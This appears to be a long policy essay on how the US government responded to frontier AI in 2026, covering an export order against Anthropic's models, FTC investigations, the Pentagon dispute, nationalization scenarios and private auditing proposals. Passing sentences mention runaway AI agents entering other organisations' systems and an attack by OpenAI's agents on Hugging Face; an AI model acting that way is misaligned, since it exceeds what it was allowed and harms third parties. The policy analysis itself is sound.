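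The talks that followed were large and improvised. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where they dealt with the Commerce Department, the Treasury, the NSA, the national cyber director and the White House science office. One Axios source said the matter drew in far more agencies than a single technical issue would normally need. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that the White House was also short of experienced people, since Sacks had stepped back from daily work and Sriram Krishnan, another architect of its AI policy, was about to leave. But specialists at the NSA and at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, judged Anthropic's first fixes inadequate and got the company to make more. The government therefore seems to have lacked a standing team for this kind of case more than it lacked experts.

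Lutnick relaxed the order on June 26, letting a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 while he kept the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). He withdrew the controls on June 30, and both models came back the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that a new filter blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did say that about the old ones, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose weakness had supposedly justified the shutdown.

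### Does June support the prediction?

The speed of the intervention, the breadth of the order and the use of a law written for other purposes all fit the pattern of waiting and then intervening abruptly. The long inactivity beforehand fits less well, because Anthropic had been working with government testers for nearly two years and the NSA was already worried. The episode was also not quite a focusing event in Birkland's sense, since the public learned of the problem only when the models became unavailable. The order may instead have been political. The Pentagon was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, and officials imposed no such order on other companies, though an administration official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos.

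An earlier case in Italy had none of that history. In March 2023, shortly after a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' chat titles and payment details, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The authority relied on European privacy law, which predates chatbots of this kind. Service returned about four weeks later, after OpenAI added privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data in training. The Italian and American cases have little in common except that the government waited and then intervened abruptly, so a personal feud is a less complete explanation of the American one.

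Baumgartner and Jones would expect a burst of action to lead to a new stable arrangement. So far the action in June has produced only part of one. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models, some computing power for tests, and staff to work alongside the testers. These could make the next decision better informed. But by September the president was praising self-policing, and Lutnick was saying of Anthropic, "They've done what we asked" (Axios' *Lutnick* (2026)).

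### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick relied on two older powers. A 2018 statute lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation lets it require a licence for exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. The department can impose such a requirement by private letter, which takes effect at once and needs no public consultation. It had already used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

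Both powers concern exports, but a person who sends a question to Fable 5 receives only an answer, and the model stays on its servers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export when no technology or source code changes hands. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, and the bill would have been unnecessary if the law already covered such access.

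The government could reply that customers can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers this argument weak, because export rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export of its source code, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from the program to the code. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the government's position at least plausible, because some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build tools for cyberattacks. Even on that theory, a ban on all foreign access would depend on Anthropic's filters being inadequate, which the two sides disputed.

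On June 18, four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 statute requires, whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted.

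On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a customer that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, asked a federal judge to strike the order down. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no judge decided whether the order was lawful. Anthropic complied and negotiated. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and even a successful lawsuit could have taken longer than the 18 days the order lasted. An agency with doubtful legal authority can therefore get a company to comply as long as obeying does the company less harm than waiting for a court.

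Lutnick's final letter still allows the department to bring the licence requirement back if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, but it does not define either condition. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that the letter provides no hearing or appeal. The firm represented Legion, but readers can easily check its description of the letter against the passage it quotes.

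### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

In the autumn the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also used an old power to investigate AI companies. News of the investigation broke on September 30, amid scrutiny of security incidents that companies had not previously disclosed (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). On October 14 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Each is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) adds that the agency planned to send demands to other AI organisations and to make top executives testify.

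The FTC's power over "unfair or deceptive" business practices, which dates from 1938, works well against a company that tells customers its model is safe when its staff know otherwise. It works much less well against a company that openly releases a dangerous model, and most of the systems that runaway AI agents entered in the summer belonged to other organisations, not to consumers. An investigation under this power is still a good way for the government to learn more, because companies have to hand over records that they could previously keep to themselves.

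This is a milder form of abrupt intervention. The FTC acted after a run of incidents and used a law written for other purposes, but it asked questions first and left the models running. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) calls the habit of relying on such laws "regulatory debt", by analogy with programmers who keep patching old code. Each workaround saves time now but leaves regulators to handle the next problem with the same ill-fitting law.

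### Two drug laws that followed disasters

In 1937 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also had to rely on a misleading label. A Tennessee company, S. E. Massengill, had sold a liquid form of an antibacterial drug without testing whether the solvent was poisonous. The solvent killed more than 100 people, many of them children. Selling an untested medicine was legal, so the FDA could seize the bottles only because Massengill had called the product an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

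A bill to replace the old food and drug law had been stuck in Congress since 1933. After the deaths, Congress added a requirement that companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, and passed the bill in June 1938. If the FDA didn't object within a set period, usually 60 days, the company could sell the drug.

That rule was in force when an American company applied in 1960 to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, repeatedly found the safety evidence inadequate and asked for more. When European doctors linked the drug to severe limb defects in thousands of babies, the company still could not sell it in the United States, although it had distributed samples through doctors. Senator Estes Kefauver had spent years on a drug bill aimed mainly at high prices, with little success. News about thalidomide revived the bill in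 the summer of 1962, and by October companies had to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe, and wait for the FDA's explicit approval before selling it.

Thalidomide's problem was safety, which the 1938 law already covered. Congress responded with a rule about effectiveness because the bill before it contained one. Daniel Carpenter argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that FDA staff had already begun to judge effectiveness in the 1950s, so the law partly confirmed what they were doing. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs had fallen by more than half after the law passed, and that patients had lost more than they gained from it. Part of the fall probably had other causes, because the number also fell in Britain, which had no such law in the 1960s.

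Both laws still left the FDA better able to judge drugs, because companies had to supply evidence before they could sell. The agency's chemists and doctors learned from every application. The June order, by contrast, ended without creating a general duty for AI companies to provide evidence.

### Romano's case against laws made in a crisis

The legal scholar Roberta Romano is much more critical of such laws. Her example in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005) is the law Congress passed in July 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. One provision barred accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to companies whose books they audited. Most of the studies Romano reviewed had found that such consulting did not make audits worse, and Congress paid almost no attention to them. In her account, legislators under pressure to do something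 adopt proposals that advocates have already prepared, whether or not they would have prevented the scandal. The mistakes then last because a repeal is as easy to block as any other bill. In later work, Romano proposed that such laws expire unless Congress reviews and renews them.

John Coffee, another scholar of corporate law, replied in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) that reformers who wait for a calm moment usually pass nothing. He argues that only a crisis can offset the advantage in organising that Olson described, and only temporarily. Because industry gradually weakens the law afterwards, he thinks reformers have good reason to pass what they can during the crisis.

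Romano and Coffee agree that legislators in a crisis know little, but disagree about whether they would do better later. The 1938 law suggests that legislators' ignorance matters less when the law doesn't require them to settle technical questions themselves. Congress did not have to know which solvents were poisonous, because it made companies produce the evidence and had an agency review it. In 2002, by contrast, Congress wrote specific rules that went against the research.

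A government can also respond to the same crisis both quickly and slowly. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks, but the recommendations of the 9/11 Commission did not become law until 2004. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, proposes a similar commission for AI, which would have six months to produce its first report. The commission would work only if Congress were still interested when the report arrived.

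Romano's complaint about lasting mistakes doesn't apply well to the June order, because Lutnick could correct any error with another letter, and did so within three weeks. But an agency that can act by letter can also easily repeat the mistake, or apply its standard to one company and not to the next.

### Why most incidents produce no law

Disasters lead to laws less often than a study of only those that did would suggest. In 2017 attackers stole personal data on about 147 million people from the credit bureau Equifax. Congress made credit freezes free but passed no general law on data security, and the FTC and other authorities used existing powers to reach a settlement of at least $575 million. After a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut in December 2012, a bill to extend background checks on gun buyers got 54 votes in the Senate, six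 short of the 60 it needed.

| Event | Visible victims | Proposal ready | Agency ready to use new powers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massengill's elixir, 1937 | More than 100 deaths | Yes, since 1933 | FDA | Safety evidence before sale |
| Thalidomide, 1961–62 | Thousands of babies, mostly abroad | Yes, on a different problem | FDA | Proof of effectiveness and FDA approval |
| Enron and WorldCom, 2001–02 | Workers and investors who lost savings | Yes | Securities and Exchange Commission | Detailed accounting law |
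| Sandy Hook, 2012 | 26 deaths | Yes | Existing background check system | Bill failed in the Senate |
| Equifax, 2017 | Few people who could trace a loss to it | Competing bills | FTC, in part | Settlement and free credit freezes |
| Fable 5, 2026 | None known | Draft bill, days old | CAISI could test but not order | Order withdrawn after 18 days |

Most of the successes had visible victims and a ready proposal, unlike Equifax. Sandy Hook had both too, but the National Rifle Association led a well-organised opposition with enough allies in the Senate to block the bill. The accounting industry was too discredited by the scandal to do the same in 2002. How an AI disaster affects the industry's standing may therefore matter as much as how many people it hurts. Six cases can't establish this firmly, and someone could choose others that show a different pattern.

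If Romano is right about Sarbanes–Oxley, the drug laws differed from it in the kind of rule they imposed. They required companies to produce evidence for an existing agency whose scientists could understand it. CAISI has some scientists who could do the same for AI, but it has no power to demand evidence from companies.

It takes far less to prompt an order from the executive branch than a new law. The June order on Fable 5 took one report from a credible company, one secretary's signature and about a day, though there were no known victims. More such orders are therefore likely after fairly minor incidents, at least while officials have broad emergency powers and few gentler ones. A new law probably requires harm that the public can see. If that happens soon, the FRONTIER Act will be the obvious bill to pass, much as Kefauver's was in 1962, and Congress may well adopt its audits and incident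 reports whatever the disaster was.

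## The case that the state will take direction of AI development

The export order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days, and then Anthropic went back to deciding who could use its models. People who predict state direction expect such periods of control to become longer and more frequent, until officials routinely decide what AI companies build or deploy. This could happen without the government ever owning a share in any of those companies.

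### Why light-touch government may not last

Barnett and Scher call their Light-Touch scenario "untenable". They expect governments to get more involved as AI becomes important to armed forces and economies, and they have not seen a credible account of how private companies would stay in control when that happens.

Suppose a model can break into an enemy's communications network faster than any team of people. If the government leaves the model under the company's control, the company can refuse to let the armed forces use it, change its behaviour between missions, sell it abroad, or fail to protect it from theft. Officials could accept these risks if the model only drafted letters. As models gain more military uses, officials have more reason to intervene and little reason to withdraw afterwards.

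The Cairo Review's June 2026 analysis, *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, names four developments that could push Washington further toward directing AI development: a model crossing a widely recognised danger threshold, officials learning too late about a major training run, the armed forces coming to depend on a model, or a rival country making a breakthrough. AI companies also strengthen the case for state control. When Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release because it was so good at hacking, it accepted that some models are too dangerous to treat as ordinary products. An official can easily conclude that a private company should not decide which models those are.

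These arguments give more reason to expect light-touch government to end than to expect state direction to replace it. The US Air Force depends on fighter jets built by Lockheed Martin, but Lockheed is still a private company, and a civilian agency certifies other manufacturers' airliners. A government worried about military AI could likewise write strict contracts for its own use and leave other uses to a regulator. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control of AI as high under both Light-Touch and a US National Project. They think a national project would make war more likely but misuse less likely, since fewer people would have access to the models.

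### Control without ownership

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke argued in 2024 that the likely path is "soft nationalization", in which a government adds one form of control after another as its security worries grow. They list thirteen groups of measures, including closer monitoring of a company's daily work, limits on its customers, control over its computing power, restrictions on researchers who want to work for rival countries, and government shareholdings.

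Cheng and Katzke consider outright nationalization a last resort. Google, Microsoft and Meta are each worth more than $1 trillion, and their AI work is so closely tied to the rest of their business that a government could hardly take it over without damaging the whole company. Shareholders would fight a takeover in court. The government cares mainly about a few uses, such as hacking and weapons, and it can control those without owning everything else. These obstacles might shrink if officials became as alarmed as they would be in a major war.

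Cheng and Katzke accept that the boundary between regulation and nationalization will blur, which makes their prediction hard to prove wrong. A reporting rule and a government veto over training runs would both count as steps along the same path. A harder test is whether the steps continue in the same direction, and in 2026 they did not. In June alone, the White House disclaimed mandatory licensing, told agencies to take a much harder line in military AI contracts, and imposed export controls that it then withdrew. By September, the president was praising self-policing.

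### From contract terms to seizure

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on June 5, directs national security agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system their missions depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly acted against this policy, including subcontractors. Agency heads may grant exceptions for up to a year. The memorandum also directs agencies to bring in models from several suppliers, which reduces the leverage of any one company.

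These are a customer's powers, and a company that dislikes the terms can decline to sell. Stronger measures need a law behind them.

| Measure | What the government gains | Legal power | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Use of a model on its own conditions | The ordinary right to choose what it buys | June 2026 memorandum |
| Exclusion from government supply chains | Pressure on a company that refuses its terms | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Anthropic, March 2026 |
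| Compulsory reporting | Knowledge of tests and large computing clusters | Defense Production Act of 1950 | President Biden's 2023 AI order, which Trump revoked |
| Release controls | A say over who can use a model | Export control law | Anthropic, June 2026 |
| Priority orders | First call on a company's output | Title I of the Defense Production Act | Supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic |
| Shares or special voting rights | Influence or a veto inside the company | An agreement with the company | Intel and U.S. Steel |
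| Seizure | Command of the whole business | An act of Congress, with compensation | Railways in 1917, but no AI company |

Priority orders would work best for things that a company already sells. If the Pentagon ordered a month of computing time, the government could use Title I to make a cloud company serve the Pentagon before its commercial customers. It is much less clear that the government could use the same power to make an AI company build something new, such as a version of its model without the usual safeguards.

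A government can also gain a lot of control over a company with a small stake. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, reports that the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Senior officials have reportedly held preliminary talks with AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, about taking shares or part of their profits. Senator Bernie Sanders has argued that the government should own 50 percent of large AI companies.

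Seizing AI companies would be much harder. President Wilson took over the railways in December 1917 under a law Congress had passed the year before, and the government ran them until 1920. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, but he had no such law, and the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes. At their current values, taking both OpenAI and Anthropic would cost around $2 trillion. The Cairo Review mentions a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that refers to "potential nationalization" in connection with superintelligence, but treats this as an early sign of contingency planning, not an immediate policy.

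### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The most serious test of these powers so far began as a dispute over a contract clause. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in military operations in 2024, according to a court order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic three days to accept on February 24, and it refused on February 26, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeals court's opinion.

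The two sides could have agreed about every current mission and still disagreed about that clause. Suppose no law prohibits officials from buying Americans' location records and having an AI model search them for protesters. The Pentagon's wording would let officials use Claude for this, while Anthropic's would forbid it regardless of the law. The Pentagon could reasonably argue that elected officials and judges, not a supplier, should set such limits. Anthropic could reply that the law has not caught up with what its models make possible.

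The government did much more than end a contract. President Trump and Hegseth told all federal agencies to permanently stop using Anthropic's products. They also barred defence contractors from any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, sells cloud computing to the Pentagon, so the ban, read strictly, could have cut Anthropic off from much of its money and computing power.

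On March 3, Hegseth also made a narrower decision under the 2018 supply-chain law, determining that Claude was a significant risk in the department's own systems. Officials then ordered its removal within 180 days. The department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement but chose a rarely used statute, according to Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*.

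The government lost in court over the broad ban but won over the narrow one. Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on March 26, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. She ruled for the company again in August, calling the government's record "slim" and finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal.

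The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge to Hegseth's narrower decision and in April declined to suspend it. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 the court upheld the decision two to one, finding "ample support" for it, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

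On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided when Morse wrote on November 20.

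So far, judges have let the Pentagon choose its suppliers but have not let the government stop a company from doing business with everyone else. The exclusion lost Anthropic a customer, but it did not get the Pentagon a version of Claude without the two prohibitions. The main effect may be on other companies, since Anthropic warns in its petition that they too could be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

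The government may also have needed Anthropic more than its orders suggested. The Cairo Review cites reports from early June that the NSA was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. The NSA is part of the department that had ordered Anthropic's products out of its systems three months earlier. A threat to stop using a company's model is less convincing as long as that model is clearly the best at something the military wants.

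### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, five days after the self-policing accord, President Trump announced a federal "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Its leaders include Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and the chairman of the FTC (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Trump said it would coordinate the government's efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI but did not say what powers it would have (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026).

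A president cannot give a task force legal powers that Congress has not granted, so for now the force has only the powers its members already hold. The FTC, for example, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic ten days after the announcement. The June memorandum makes Clayton responsible for ending intelligence contracts with companies that repeatedly violate its policy, and for helping to write the methods security agencies will use to test AI. But no member can order a company to start or stop training a model.

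The force's membership suggests that the White House sees AI largely as a matter of national security. However, Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Trump said the force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and AI companies. The force's main task is to promote American AI. If it later gains powers over safety, it will have the same conflict of interest as the agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear reactors in the 1950s.

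### A forecast from May 2025

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes a three-hour workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. The organisers asked them to imagine that by the end of 2035 someone in the United States had built the first AI system that makes AI research ten times faster, and to estimate the chance that a project led by the US government had built and acquired it.

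The average answer was 34 percent. The forecasters averaged 28 percent and the policy experts 40 percent. Participants also gave ranges that they were 90 percent confident would contain an ideally informed forecaster's estimate. On average, these ran from 11 to 61 percent.

Under the organisers' strict definition, the government had to decide whether and when to start or stop developing the model, acquire the finished model, and be free to deploy it. This would exclude a case in which the president received daily reports on a company's training run and could halt it, but never did, and the company kept the model. It would also exclude a law that made companies hand over a copy of any militarily important model once they had trained it. The June order against Anthropic would not have counted either, so the chance of state direction in the broader sense is probably higher than 34 percent.

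The organisers also asked what form a government-led project would take.

| Form of project | Chance | A reason for it | A reason against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government coordinates several laboratories | 14% | It does not have to pick a winner | Rival companies may work together badly |
| One company under a voluntary contract | 9% | The company gets money and some legal protection | Several companies are strong candidates |
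| A government laboratory from start to finish | 4% | Government could ban private work and hire the researchers | Government laboratories are far behind in talent |
| Government takes over a company's project midway | 4% | A sudden disaster could prompt it | Staff might resign in protest |
| Government compels a company to build it | 3% | It would be a quick response to a military rival | Companies are already trying to build it |

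Participants assigned only 7 of the 34 percentage points to a takeover or legal compulsion, so most of their estimate comes from projects that companies might join willingly. They gave a 46 percent chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control such a project if there were one.

Discussion barely changed anyone's mind, and the participants' initial estimates accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in their final ones. Some of their reasoning also needs updating. Four of them thought such a system might arrive within several years, before a slow-moving government could organise a project. The Cairo Review reports that in June 2026 Anthropic described models as getting closer to improving themselves without human help, which makes that concern more pressing. But the government is also far more involved with AI companies than it was in May 2025. It is hard to say which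 change matters more.

### What past inventions suggest

Forecasters often start with a base rate, which is how often something happened in comparable cases. To find one, the workshop's organisers counted how many of 35 past American technologies came from government-led projects. The result depended heavily on which technologies they compared with AI.

| Type of technology | Share that were government-led |
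|---|---|
| Historically important AI models | 23% |
| General-purpose technologies, which spread through the whole economy | 40% |
| Technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses | 57% |
| Ambitious science and engineering projects | 63% |
| Projects costing more than 0.1% of US GDP | 78% |

Giving every type equal weight produces an estimate of 59 percent, with a range of 21 to 88 percent. Eight of the eleven participants raised their estimates after seeing these figures, but the group still ended up far below 59 percent. The participants were probably right to discount the figure for very expensive projects. Governments have often led such projects because nobody else would pay for them, but private companies already spend more on AI each year than 0.1 percent of US GDP, which is about $30 billion.

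A separate study covers 27.5 important innovations since 1886, with some cases given partial weight. The US government counts as controlling an innovation if it made at least half of the important decisions. By that measure, it controlled 28 percent of the innovations overall, 35 percent during the world wars and the Cold War, and 19 percent in peacetime. Among the eight most expensive, it controlled 38 percent.

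Such small samples can give only rough guidance. If the 27.5 cases were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 47 percent. The gap between war and peace is even less certain. The study counts 2.33 of 12 peacetime innovations as government-controlled, so if the government had controlled two more, the peacetime rate would be 36 percent and the gap would disappear. Classifying a case can also require judgement. For example, university researchers built an early electronic computer under a military contract, and the study gives the government a third of the credit.

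The two sets of figures don't confirm each other either, because they draw on the same kinds of technology. They differ partly because they include different cases. The study of 27.5 innovations counts the automobile as not controlled by the US government, whereas the workshop's organisers left it out because its development was international. Leaving out foreign inventions raises the government's share. It also better suits the workshop's question, which is about a system assumed to come from the United States.

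### Can a government direct what it does not understand?

Four of the workshop participants expected the government to keep to a supporting role, either because it favors free markets or because it lacks expertise. The lack of expertise is a serious objection to state direction, because officials who cannot tell a good training plan from a bad one are unlikely to run a successful AI project.

A government needs much less knowledge to command a company than to do the company's work. The Commerce Department got Anthropic to shut down two models without giving any technical evidence. Being unable to predict what a model will do can even help the government defend excluding it in court. At a hearing in May on the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude, two of the three judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI tools and the government's distrust of the supplier were enough to justify the decision,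 according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is a common example of successful state direction. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, was an army engineer, not a nuclear physicist. He controlled the money, sites and deadlines, while the physicist Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that designed the bombs and the chemical company DuPont built the reactors that made plutonium. Groves could rely on experts partly because they wanted the bomb to work as much as he did. A test in the desert would also show him clearly whether the device worked.

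Whether the government can command AI companies in the same way depends on how easily it can check that they have obeyed. If it orders a company to take a model offline, anyone with an account can see whether the model is still available. If it demands access for the armed forces, officers will soon know whether they have it. But the June memorandum also requires military AI to be reliable and controllable, and officials without technical capacity could not tell whether a company had achieved that, because a model might pass every test they knew how to run and still fail in use. A poorly informed government is therefore better at controlling who uses AI than at making AI safe.

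China's government has much stronger powers over its companies, including model registration, control of computing resources and direct instructions from officials. But according to the Cairo Review, it prefers steering private AI companies to taking them over, because a takeover could drive away the best researchers and slow the work down. An American government would have the same problem, since it could seize a company's chips and model weights but could not easily keep staff who wanted to leave. This is a good reason to expect even governments with the power to take over AI companies to direct them through contracts and pressure instead.

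### R Street's case against state control

The R Street Institute opposes both nationalization and milder forms of state ownership such as government shareholdings. It argues that officials would choose which companies and technical approaches to support, and that companies would spend more effort pleasing politicians, whereas competition lets many people try different ideas and drops the ones that fail. Its example is the airline regulator that Stigler also criticised. Alfred Kahn, the economist President Carter put in charge of it, concluded that industry had captured it so thoroughly that the only solution was to abolish it. R Street also fears that the United States would lose its lead in AI and that officials would pressure companies over their models' output. It prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to every industry.

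The argument about speech is strong because a model, unlike a steel mill, answers questions about politics for millions of people. The argument about innovation is weaker. R Street credits the internet's success to free experimentation, but the internet's predecessor was a Defense Department project, and private companies did most of their experimenting later. State direction may do less harm while a technology is expensive and has one main goal than after thousands of businesses have found uses for it. Frontier AI is expensive, but thousands of businesses have already found uses for it.

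R Street's essay opposes nationalization, as do the *Wall Street Journal*'s editorial board and David Sacks, which shows that a move towards it would divide the president's own supporters. But R Street also reports that the Trump administration took direct stakes in a dozen companies within a year. Support for free markets therefore seems to restrain the government less than some workshop participants expected. Shareholdings would also give the government mixed motives. If it owned half of OpenAI, it would be entitled to half of the profits, so it would lose money whenever it delayed a model it considered dangerous.

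## The case that private auditors and licensed overseers will fill the gap

Supporters of third-party oversight want private specialists to check AI companies and government to check the specialists. They think this suits a government that knows little about AI, because officials can often tell whether experts are competent without being able to do the experts' work. An outside auditor also need not own any of the company, whereas a government that owned half of OpenAI would lose money whenever it delayed a model.

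Officials could, for example, give two auditors the same model without telling either about the other. If only one demonstrates a serious flaw, officials know that the other missed it, even if they could not have found it themselves. They could also have an engineer plant a flaw in a test copy and see which auditors notice it. Neither method would reveal a flaw that every auditor misses. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists, and that private auditing would stop any single institution from having too much power over AI oversight.

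### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that governments license private regulators and require companies to hire one. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would be among the regulated companies. One of their examples is the risk that someone uses a frontier model to make a biological weapon:

1. The government sets the outcome. Here, a regulator's tests must justify high confidence that a model gives attackers no extra help in making certain toxins.
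2. Private testing companies apply for licences, and a government expert group judges whether their methods are good enough.
3. By a set date, every frontier developer must sign a contract with a licensed regulator and pay for its services.
4. The regulator designs the tests, sets requirements and can penalise a developer that breaks them.
5. The government audits the regulators, and can restrict or revoke the licence of one that falls short.

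Developers can switch regulators, so regulators have a reason to find cheaper and less disruptive methods. They are not supposed to compete by being lenient, because each must achieve the same outcome to keep its licence. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an earlier version of the proposal, says this approach differs from self-regulation because government, not the company, decides what regulation must achieve.

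Licensing private regulators works best when officials can measure the outcome. If self-driving cars overseen by one regulator crash twice as often as everyone else's, officials can see it in the accident figures. AI disasters would be much rarer than car crashes. Suppose a careful regulator keeps the chance of a disaster at each company at 0.1 percent a year, while a careless one lets it rise to 1 percent. If each oversees five companies for five years, the careful regulator has a 98 percent chance of seeing no disasters, and the careless one still has a 78 percent chance. Officials would therefore have to judge the regulators' methods instead of their results, which takes much more expertise.

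Hadfield and Clark also argue that a government could oversee five or ten regulators instead of, say, 1,000 companies. But only a few companies build frontier models, so overseeing regulators instead would do little to reduce the government's workload there. Hadfield and Clark accept that two or three companies could not support a competitive market of regulators. Their proposal therefore seems better suited to the many businesses that use AI, such as banks and drone makers, than to frontier developers.

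### Protection from lawsuits as a reward

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary system. A government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards, and a developer could choose one to certify it and audit it every year. In return, nobody could sue the developer under tort law (the law of civil wrongs, such as negligence) over harm that users caused by misusing its models. If a criminal used a certified developer's model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital could sue the criminal but not the developer.

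A developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent would lose this protection. The protection also would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, so Hugging Face could still sue over an attack like the one by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Dean Ball compares AI companies to telephone companies, which do not have to compensate victims of phone fraud. He also worries that, without such a system, judges and juries with no special knowledge of AI would write the first real safety standards.

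Protection from lawsuits may be too small a reward to attract companies. Suppose certification and the safeguards it requires cost a developer $40 million a year. If it expects lawsuits over misuse to cost $100 million a year, it saves $60 million a year by joining. If courts rarely blame developers for what users do, lawsuits may cost it only $10 million, and it will stay out. Ball's proposal would therefore attract the fewest companies where courts already put the least pressure on them.

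Ball expects some developers to look for the most lenient certifier. To discourage this, the commission could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would strip every developer it had certified of protection from lawsuits at once. Each developer would then have a reason to avoid a certifier that tolerated carelessness in others. But if one body certified most of the industry, officials might hesitate to expose all those companies to lawsuits because of one company's failure. Ball also suggests softer versions, such as limiting the protection to incidents that cause less than $500 million in damage.

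### What an auditor would see

Brundage and colleagues, who include Ball and staff of several organisations that test AI, focus on what an auditor would need to examine. They propose four levels of assurance, meaning how much confidence an audit can justify.

| Level | Length | What auditors would see | What they could establish | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
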